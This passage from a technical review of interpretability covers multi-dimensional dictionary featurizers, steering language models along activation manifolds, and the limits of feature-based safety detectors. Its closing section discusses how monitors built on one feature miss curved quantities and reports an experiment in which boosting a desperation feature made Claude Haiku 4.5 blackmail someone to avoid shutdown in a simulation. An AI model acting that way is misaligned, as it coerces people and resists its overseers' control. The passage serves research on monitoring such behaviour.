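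SMixAE and MFA are two other recent methods with multi-dimensional entries. SMixAE improved when Fel and colleagues removed its rectifier, which works much like a ReLU, and selected blocks by their norm on each input. MFA, a mixture of factor analysers, has a more fundamental problem because it models each activation as coming from one component. When several components could have produced an activation, MFA averages their reconstructions with weights that add up to 1.

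An average of this kind cannot represent a sum. Suppose one factor contributes $(2,0)$ and another $(0,2)$, so the activation is $(2,2)$. Averaging them gives at best $(1,1)$. With four perpendicular factors of equal size, the best average is a quarter of the true activation, which leaves $(3/4)^2$, or 56%, of the variance unexplained and accounts for 44%. MFA's overall reconstruction levelled off close to this, at 47%. When Fel and colleagues picked several of MFA's learned subspaces and added their contributions, they recovered most of each factor, but this departs from MFA's assumption about where activations come from.

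These artificial activations satisfy the assumption behind block sparsity exactly, so the test shows that training can find such structure where it exists, but not whether real networks have it. An outside test on similar data was less favourable. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained Grassmannian featurizers with three-dimensional blocks, and the best-matching block recovered 0.77 of a factor's variance on average. An ordinary autoencoder of equal size scored 0.36, or 0.65 after they grouped its atoms by firing statistics. When factors tended to occur together, the grouped score fell to 0.59 and the block score did not change. Jerpelea and Ananthram used one standard setting, while Fel and colleagues reported the best of many, which may partly explain the less favourable result.

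The main fault they found was that two blocks often shared one curved factor. The two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of the factor, rather than different stretches of it as tiles would. The factors that split varied with the random starting point, and each factor fit into a single block in at least one of ten runs. Splitting still occurred when there were exactly as many blocks as factors, and every factor split when eight blocks were allowed to be active but only four factors were present.

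Jerpelea and Ananthram tracked 83 such pairs through training and found that both blocks began representing the factor early, then diverged as each specialised in what the other missed. They do not fully understand why. Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from the largest norm down and skips any block that overlaps too much with one already chosen. This makes blocks compete to represent the whole factor. The share of well-recovered manifolds rose from 77% to 90%.

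### The cost of naming the active entries

In a real network nobody knows the true factors, and larger blocks always reconstruct better, so reconstruction alone cannot show which block size is right. Fel and colleagues instead asked how many bits it takes to transmit an activation from DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without labels, to within a fixed error. To choose that error, they rounded the activations more and more coarsely. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until the rounded activations explained less than 80% of the original variance, so they allowed an error of 20% of the variance in their main comparison.

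The total has four parts:

$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L(\text{strengths}) + L(\text{residual}) + \tfrac1N L(\text{dictionary})$$

The first term is the code length needed to identify which $k$ of the $G$ entries are active. The residual is what the reconstruction leaves out. The dictionary is sent only once, so its code length is divided across the $N$ tokens.

If a dictionary has 8,192 blocks of three directions each and 16 blocks are active, identifying the active blocks takes $\log_2\binom{8192}{16}$, or about 164 bits. An ordinary autoencoder that treats the same directions as separate atoms has 24,576 entries. It needs 48 active atoms to use as many strengths, and identifying them takes about 497 bits. Each active block or atom takes about ten bits to identify, but a block has three strengths and an atom has one. Describing a strength takes about $\tfrac12\log_2(1+v/\delta)$ more bits,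 where $v$ is its variance and $\delta$ is the tolerated error, so a strength whose variance is 15 times the error takes two bits. Describing movement within an active block therefore takes far fewer bits than switching on another atom.

For the Grassmannian version, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and the best size fell as the number of blocks grew. They beat blocks of size 1, which amount to an ordinary autoencoder, at every number of blocks and level of sparsity tested. But each comparison increased the size of the blocks while keeping the total number and the number active fixed, so the part of the description that names the active blocks stayed the same length. The descriptions were shorter because the residual was smaller, and larger blocks had more directions and more active strengths to reduce it.

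The advantage also depends on the design. For the vanilla version, the best block size ranged from 1 to 3 across settings, so an ordinary autoencoder, with a block size of 1, sometimes did as well as any with larger blocks. Fel and colleagues describe the minima as shallow and trust the direction of the effect more than any particular size.

### How many dimensions a block uses

A block does not always use all its dimensions. Fel and colleagues measured how many it uses with the stable rank, which is the total variance of a block's strengths divided by the variance along its strongest direction. In DINOv3 the average levelled off at around three, even for blocks of 16 dimensions. Fel and colleagues suggest that this is because images are projections of a three-dimensional world.

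The stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions, though. The block for curve orientation in InceptionV1 needs six dimensions for its first three Fourier modes. But the first mode has 59% of the variance across two dimensions, so the strongest direction has at least 29.5%, and the stable rank cannot exceed 3.4. The effective rank measures how evenly the variance is spread and counts weak directions more fully. By that measure, 16-dimensional blocks in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions used about ten dimensions, and those in the group lasso version used about three. Calling a block "about three-dimensional" because of its stable rank therefore fairly describes where most of the variance lies, but doesn't reliably show how many coordinates a precise reading would need.

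Some blocks follow physical quantities. The researchers rendered twelve three-dimensional models while moving a simulated sun, and searched for blocks that varied with the lighting on all twelve. The norm of one block followed the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another block followed the amount of cast shadow. These are good examples of continuous features that do not depend on the object, but weaker evidence that such features need several dimensions, because a single atom's strength could also follow the brightness.

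### Language models and robots

The closest test on language models comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, whose subspace-aware autoencoder also selects groups by norm. To let the groups differ in size, it adds a penalty

$$\lambda\sum_g \lVert D_gE_g\rVert_*$$

to the reconstruction error. Here $E_g$ encodes group $g$, $D_g$ decodes it, and the nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ adds up how strongly the group passes on each of its dimensions, which pushes unneeded ones towards zero. On artificial data the penalty worked only partly. It lowered the effective rank of groups that had learned one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, when the right answer was 1.

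Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution uses a single group for a whole feature if activations fill a sphere evenly in that feature's subspace, only one group may be active, and the penalty is not too strong. The proof does not cover several features at once, which is the usual situation in a language model.

They then compared a dictionary of 4,096 groups of six directions in GPT-2, with 20 groups active at a time, to ordinary autoencoders that had 24,576 atoms and 120 active at a time. The table gives the best score any of the ordinary autoencoders achieved on each measure.

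| Measure | Ordinary atoms | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model performance kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption in ten families of concepts (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying which member of a family is present | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Predicting activity from an automatic description | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption occurs when the main entries for a concept stay weak and other entries represent it instead. The third row is the most relevant to continuous quantities. For families such as weekdays or colours, the researchers chose the group, or up to six atoms, that best detected the family, then trained a linear classifier to identify the member from their strengths. The groups carried much more information about the member than the atoms did. Choosing atoms by how well they detect the family may disadvantage them, though, because an atom for Tuesday alone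 would identify Tuesday well but detect the family poorly.

The lower score for automatic descriptions is a practical drawback. The test used only the norm of each group, and one description may not cover everything a group responds to. For example, one group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its six-dimensional space.

In Mistral 7B, eight groups respond to month names, and two of them supply 67% of the eight groups' activity. One group contains the whole ring of months in calendar order. The months are less diluted than in the ordinary autoencoder, whose 12 leading atoms supplied 28%, but they still do not have a single entry in the dictionary.

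Later work applied the vanilla block-sparse featurizer to models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares it with ordinary autoencoders, treated as blocks of size 1, with both trained on about 52 million activations. Single blocks predicted quantities such as the position of the robot's hand better than single atoms did, especially in the middle and later layers. The average stable rank of 16-dimensional blocks was 5.3, so the figure of about three does not hold for every kind of model.

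The same researchers looked for the smallest set of entries they could edit to redirect the robot from one object to another. The table gives the size of that set and how much of the effect of swapping the full activation, as a share, the edit reproduced in new scenes.

| Place of the edit | Blocks | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Token for the object's name | 2.15 entries, 83.8% | 3.50 entries, 81.9% |
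| Image tokens | 20.4 entries, 84.6% | 36.3 entries, 97.3% |
| Token from which the model reads the action | 1 entry, 99.7% | 1 entry, 98.2% |

Blocks needed fewer entries in the first two places, but each block had three dimensions, so the edits used more coordinates, about 6.5 against 3.5 with atoms for the object's name. Atoms also transferred better at the image tokens. In 60 trials per method on a real robot, edits to the object's name led the robot to complete the task with the substituted object 93% of the time with blocks and 75% with atoms.

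### Multiplying two readings

Dooms and Gauderis change what an entry computes. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), each basic entry takes two linear readings of the activation and multiplies them:

$$z_i = (\mathbf{l}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})(\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

For activations scaled to length 1, the training loss measures how well the sum $\sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{l}_i\mathbf{r}_i^\top$ reconstructs $\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^\top$, the table of all pairwise products of coordinates. A further penalty discourages dictionary entries that are active on many inputs.

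Products suit curves because equations built from products can describe curves. On a ring with coordinates $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, the squares of the coordinates always add up to 1, so two entries that each square one coordinate can together signal the ring at any position. An entry that multiplies the two coordinates gives $\tfrac12\sin 2\theta$, which depends on the position but repeats every half turn. Any entry whose two readings both lie in the ring's plane gives the same value at opposite points, because both readings change sign and their product stays the same. An entry can separate opposite points only if it multiplies a reading from the plane by one from outside it.

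Bilinear dictionaries are less convenient for editing activations. The entries of an ordinary or block-sparse dictionary add up to an activation, so a researcher can remove one and put the result back into the model. Bilinear entries add up to a table of products, so removing one does not directly produce a new activation.

### What a subspace leaves open

All three block-sparse featurizers fix the size of the blocks before training. If a block is too large, it can absorb unrelated features, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three one-dimensional features in a single block. They tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but the three-dimensional blocks had larger norms and were selected too often. Correcting for size caused the one-dimensional blocks to be selected too often instead. A good assignment of features to the mixed blocks would have had a lower loss than blocks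 of equal size did, but training did not reach it because features became stuck in the wrong blocks early on. Similarly, in the earlier project on groups of two, when the researchers started from a dictionary with its atoms shuffled between groups, training could not regroup the atoms correctly.

A subspace also doesn't specify the shape of the curve it contains. A two-dimensional block could hold a ring, a filled disc or two unrelated numbers, and the dictionary entry would look the same. Because any rotation of the axes is equally good, the strengths along individual axes have no fixed meaning either. Fel and colleagues fit principal components to each block's contributions and examine where different images fall. Dalili and Mahdavi likewise accept that finding meaningful coordinates inside a group often takes manual inspection. Engels and colleagues' separability and mixture tests could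 at least flag blocks whose contents divide into simpler parts.

A clean ring inside one block does not prove that the network has a two-dimensional feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a competing explanation, that a circle like the one for months comes from compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. A block would capture those twelve features as readily as a single two-dimensional feature, because it groups whatever is efficient to describe together.

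Most of the evidence for block-sparse featurizers comes from vision, where neighbouring image patches vary smoothly. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity is the wrong assumption for language or video, whose structure unfolds over time, and they expect the right kind of dictionary entry to depend on the kind of data. Dalili and Mahdavi's results suggest that groups can still help in language models, but the models they studied date from 2019 and 2023.

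The earlier project on groups of two also raised a doubt about using dictionaries for this purpose at all. A language model starts by giving each token in its vocabulary a fixed vector. A dictionary with one atom per token would rebuild each vector perfectly with a single active atom, which is as sparse as possible. But it would not capture the circle that the weekday vectors form, or the many other shapes to which the same tokens belong. This solution is still available even if each entry is a block. A network may also contain far more shapes than a dictionary has entries, in which case researchers would have to find the important ones by studying which shapes the later layers use.

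## Changing a model's behaviour along a line and along a curve

Steering a model means changing its activations while it runs, and the effect on the output can show which shapes the model's later layers use. The usual method adds a fixed vector, often the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text, and adjusts its strength. This suits a property that has its own direction, but if a quantity lies on a curve, the vector moves the activation off the curve, producing activations the model rarely or never produces by itself. Researchers at Goodfire have therefore tried moving activations along the curve instead.

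### Why a straight path leaves a circle

The midpoint of the straight line between two points on a circle of radius 1 is $\cos(\varphi/2)$ from the centre, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the points. For points 90 degrees apart, this distance is 0.71. For opposite points it is 0, so the midpoint has no angle.

Suppose the seven days of the week sit evenly around a circle, and we move an activation in a straight line from Monday to Thursday, 154 degrees away. Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day for only 29% of the line, compared with 67% of the arc between Monday and Thursday. On that part of the line, the activation is never further from the centre than 0.36 of the radius. It therefore represents Monday more and more weakly, then Tuesday and Wednesday briefly and faintly, then Thursday more and more strongly.

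A fixed vector also has different effects at different places on the circle. The vector that moves Monday's point to Tuesday's moves Friday's point back by 41 degrees, leaving that point nearest to Thursday's.

These problems are evidence against a single direction for "later in the week", but not against seven separate features, one for each day. If Monday and Thursday are separate features, the straight path from Monday to Thursday weakens the first and strengthens the second, so there is no reason to expect Tuesday to appear.

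### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths through the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They recorded the activations at the last token in layer 28, reduced them to 64 principal components, and averaged them over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth curve, a cubic spline, exactly through the averages. They took the order of the points from the activations for weekdays and months, but specified it themselves for letters and ages.

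They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens. The distance between two lists $p$ and $q$ is

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\rVert.$$

They then steered the model in 50 steps from the average for one answer to the average for another, either along the activation curve or in a straight line. At each step, they measured how far the output $p$ was from the nearest point $q$ on the output curve:

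$$-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

The sum is the overlap between the two lists, and it equals 1 when they are identical. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday has an overlap of 0.71 with one that puts all its probability on Monday, so the distance is 0.35. A split between Monday and Tuesday has a distance close to zero because the output curve runs between those two days.

The table gives the correlation of distances along the output curve with two kinds of distance between activations, followed by the total departure from the output curve over the 50 steps.

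| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, curved path | Departure, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight path departed 2.8 times as far as the curved one. Probability passed from each answer to the next along the curve, but jumped between distant answers along the line. Near the line's midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows this for weekdays, where some predicted tokens on the straight path are not days. We would expect this since the days are arranged in a circle and the signal for any day is weakest near the centre.

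The totals exaggerate the difference for weekdays. A total of 0.93 over 50 steps corresponds to a typical overlap of about 98% with the nearest point on the output curve, compared with 99% for the curved path. For ages, the figures are 76% and 90%. The measure also barely penalises a jump from Monday to Thursday, because both ends lie on the output curve. The order in which the answers appear is therefore better evidence for the curved path than the totals are.

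Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a series of outputs along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce them. The search started from a straight line, but the resulting paths bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in these paths and the straight line for 42%. Months and letters gave similar results, but for ages the curve accounted for only 47% and the line for 24%. For every task except weekdays, the search included a small penalty on changes in the activation's length, which could itself favour a curved path. The weekday result avoids this problem, and it is good evidence because the search did not use the activation curve.

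These experiments concern how the model represents an answer it has already computed. Llama does its month arithmetic around layer 18, and layer 28 is near the end of the network. Wurgaft and colleagues leave steering intermediate quantities to future work.

### A grid of words and a car in a valley

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested arrangements that the model could learn only from its prompt. They assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the points of a five-by-five grid, and gave Llama a sequence of 2,048 words in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The average activations for the 25 words formed a bent sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the model's predictions up or down within a column of the grid, and moving along the other shifted them sideways. Moving along a straight path again made the predictions jump.

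The model could not have learned this arrangement from word statistics in its training text, as it could have for months. The experiment shows that the sheet gives separate control of two coordinates. But because the researchers used the true grid positions to fit the sheet, the experiment does not show that anyone could have found those coordinates without knowing the grid.

In the small network that predicts images of a car in a valley, the curve for the car's position almost forms a closed loop, because the network's activations are similar when the car is at the wall at one end and at the goal at the other. Straight-line distance between activations therefore had almost no correlation with distance along the output curve (0.06), while distance along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99. The high correlation is largely a result of the method, because the researchers calculated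 the "output" probabilities from each activation's distance to points on the same activation curve. The images provide independent evidence, because the car moved smoothly in them only when the activations were changed along the curve.

### Moving a mean without widening the spread

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found an easily missed side effect of steering a model along a straight line. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right mean and standard deviation. With the standard deviation held at 100, the average activations for means from 300 to 700 lay on a curve.

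The researchers then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700, stopping at 500. The straight path reached a mean of 500, so it would seem to have worked to someone who checked only the mean, but it made the predictions much more spread out. The curved path kept the spread close to its original value. For comparison, an even mixture of the distributions centred on 300 and 700 has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224.

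Sarfati and colleagues also varied the mean and standard deviation together, which gave a surface. They could not reconstruct it by adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the standard deviation. A path fitted at one standard deviation may therefore be wrong at another, and researchers may need examples of many combinations of the two values. The study supports Wurgaft and colleagues' results but is not independent of them, since both papers come from Goodfire and share several authors.

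### Giving the straight method the same information

The comparison in Llama 3.1 gave the curve two advantages. First, the curve passed through the average activation for every answer between the endpoints, while the straight path used only the averages for the endpoints themselves. Replacing the model's activation with its average for Tuesday should produce "Tuesday" whether the model represents the days as a ring or as seven separate features. Second, the curved method changed only 64 dimensions and kept the rest of what the model had computed from the prompt, while the straight method replaced the whole activation at each step.

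A fairer straight-line method would change the same 64 dimensions and move in short segments, from Monday's average to Tuesday's, then to Wednesday's. On an ideal circle, the midpoint of such a segment is 0.90 of the radius from the centre for weekdays and 0.97 for months, so the segments stay close to the curve. Bhalla and colleagues moved gradually from Wednesday to Thursday along one such segment, and the output changed smoothly. Most of the curve's advantage probably comes from knowing the intermediate values and their order, and little of it from the bend between neighbouring values.

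Steering along a straight line might also work better with trained vectors. Both Goodfire studies used a difference between averages as the baseline, but Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better and damage output quality less. Wurgaft and colleagues did not compare their curves with trained vectors or with short segments, so their results do not show that curves would still do better with equal data and tuning.

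The line and the curve from Monday to Thursday both end at Thursday's average, so a user who only wants "Thursday" does not need the curve. A curve is useful for reaching intermediate values, especially ones for which there are no examples. Researchers could test this by fitting a curve to the averages for alternate ages, then checking whether the omitted ages fall in the right places along it. If they did, the curve would capture more than the averages used to fit it.

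### When one direction is enough

Many steering tasks have no intermediate values to get right. For example, a developer may want a model to stop using a certain tone or to mention a certain subject. A single direction often works well for these tasks, as Shone and Dunlap found with neurons' output vectors. These vectors need no labelled examples, whereas the curved method needs examples across the whole range. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested their method on behaviours such as refusal or flattery, whose values may have no known order.

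Even for a simple target, it can be hard to tell which direction will work. A May 2026 note from Anthropic describes two features that are both active on the word "green" and promote similar output words. Suppressing one changed the model's answer to a question about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the other left that answer unchanged, but changed the answer to a question about green's hexadecimal code from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. This second feature mainly drives later features for writing colour codes.

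The researchers then gave a language model groups of three to five similar features and asked it to pick out the one in each group that would steer the answer. They scored each ranking from 0, if the right feature came first, to 1, if it came last, so random guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, the model scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words that each feature promotes and the later features it drives improved the score to 0.355. The test used only ten groups, but it suggests that the texts that most strongly activate a feature are a poor guide to what it does.

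Hewitt's experiments give reason for caution in interpreting successful steering of any kind. He trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third. The first result doesn't mean that the model represents the four tasks as different strengths of one feature. Likewise, a path that produces the desired outputs is not necessarily one the model uses. The bent paths that Wurgaft and colleagues found by searching are more convincing because they resemble activations that occur naturally.

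### What a detector on one feature misses

Families of features also matter for monitoring, where detectors use a model's activations to catch unwanted behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that such detectors are becoming more important at Anthropic because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If the relevant quantity lies on a curve, a detector built on one feature will miss much of its range.

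Suppose a quantity lies on a circle of radius 1, and a detector raises an alarm when the activation along one direction exceeds 0.9. The detector covers 52 of the 360 degrees, so covering the whole circle requires seven detectors. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 widens each detector's range to 120 degrees but makes false alarms from other features more likely. A detector could instead measure the activation's length in the circle's plane, but that length, like a block's norm, would not show the quantity's value.

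Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for lines of 35 to 55 characters. A detector built on that feature would miss a line of 100 characters, even though the model was still counting. A researcher auditing the model could see that the feature was inactive and wrongly conclude that the model was not tracking line length.

Sarfati and colleagues come closest to testing this with trained detectors. A probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the range. This is evidence of a curve only if the researcher resets the probe's threshold for each pair, because a probe that divides the values at 325 puts 400 and 450 on the same side and would fail to separate them even on a straight line. Either way, the original probe is not reliable across the whole range. A set of linear probes trained on all nine means from 300 to 700 identified the correct mean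 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. Linear detectors can therefore monitor a curved quantity if there are enough of them and their training examples cover the range.

For safety, the main uncertainty is whether the quantities developers most want to monitor lie on curves. The curves in these experiments represent numbers, dates, letters and positions. Anthropic's researchers found a group of similar-looking features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, but had no evidence that these were points on a curve. When they strengthened the features one at a time in a simulated scenario, only one made the model blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. That feature drives later features for acting on desperation, while the others drive features for discussing it. A monitor for this behaviour would need to track the right feature, and tracking the others as well could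 just add false alarms.
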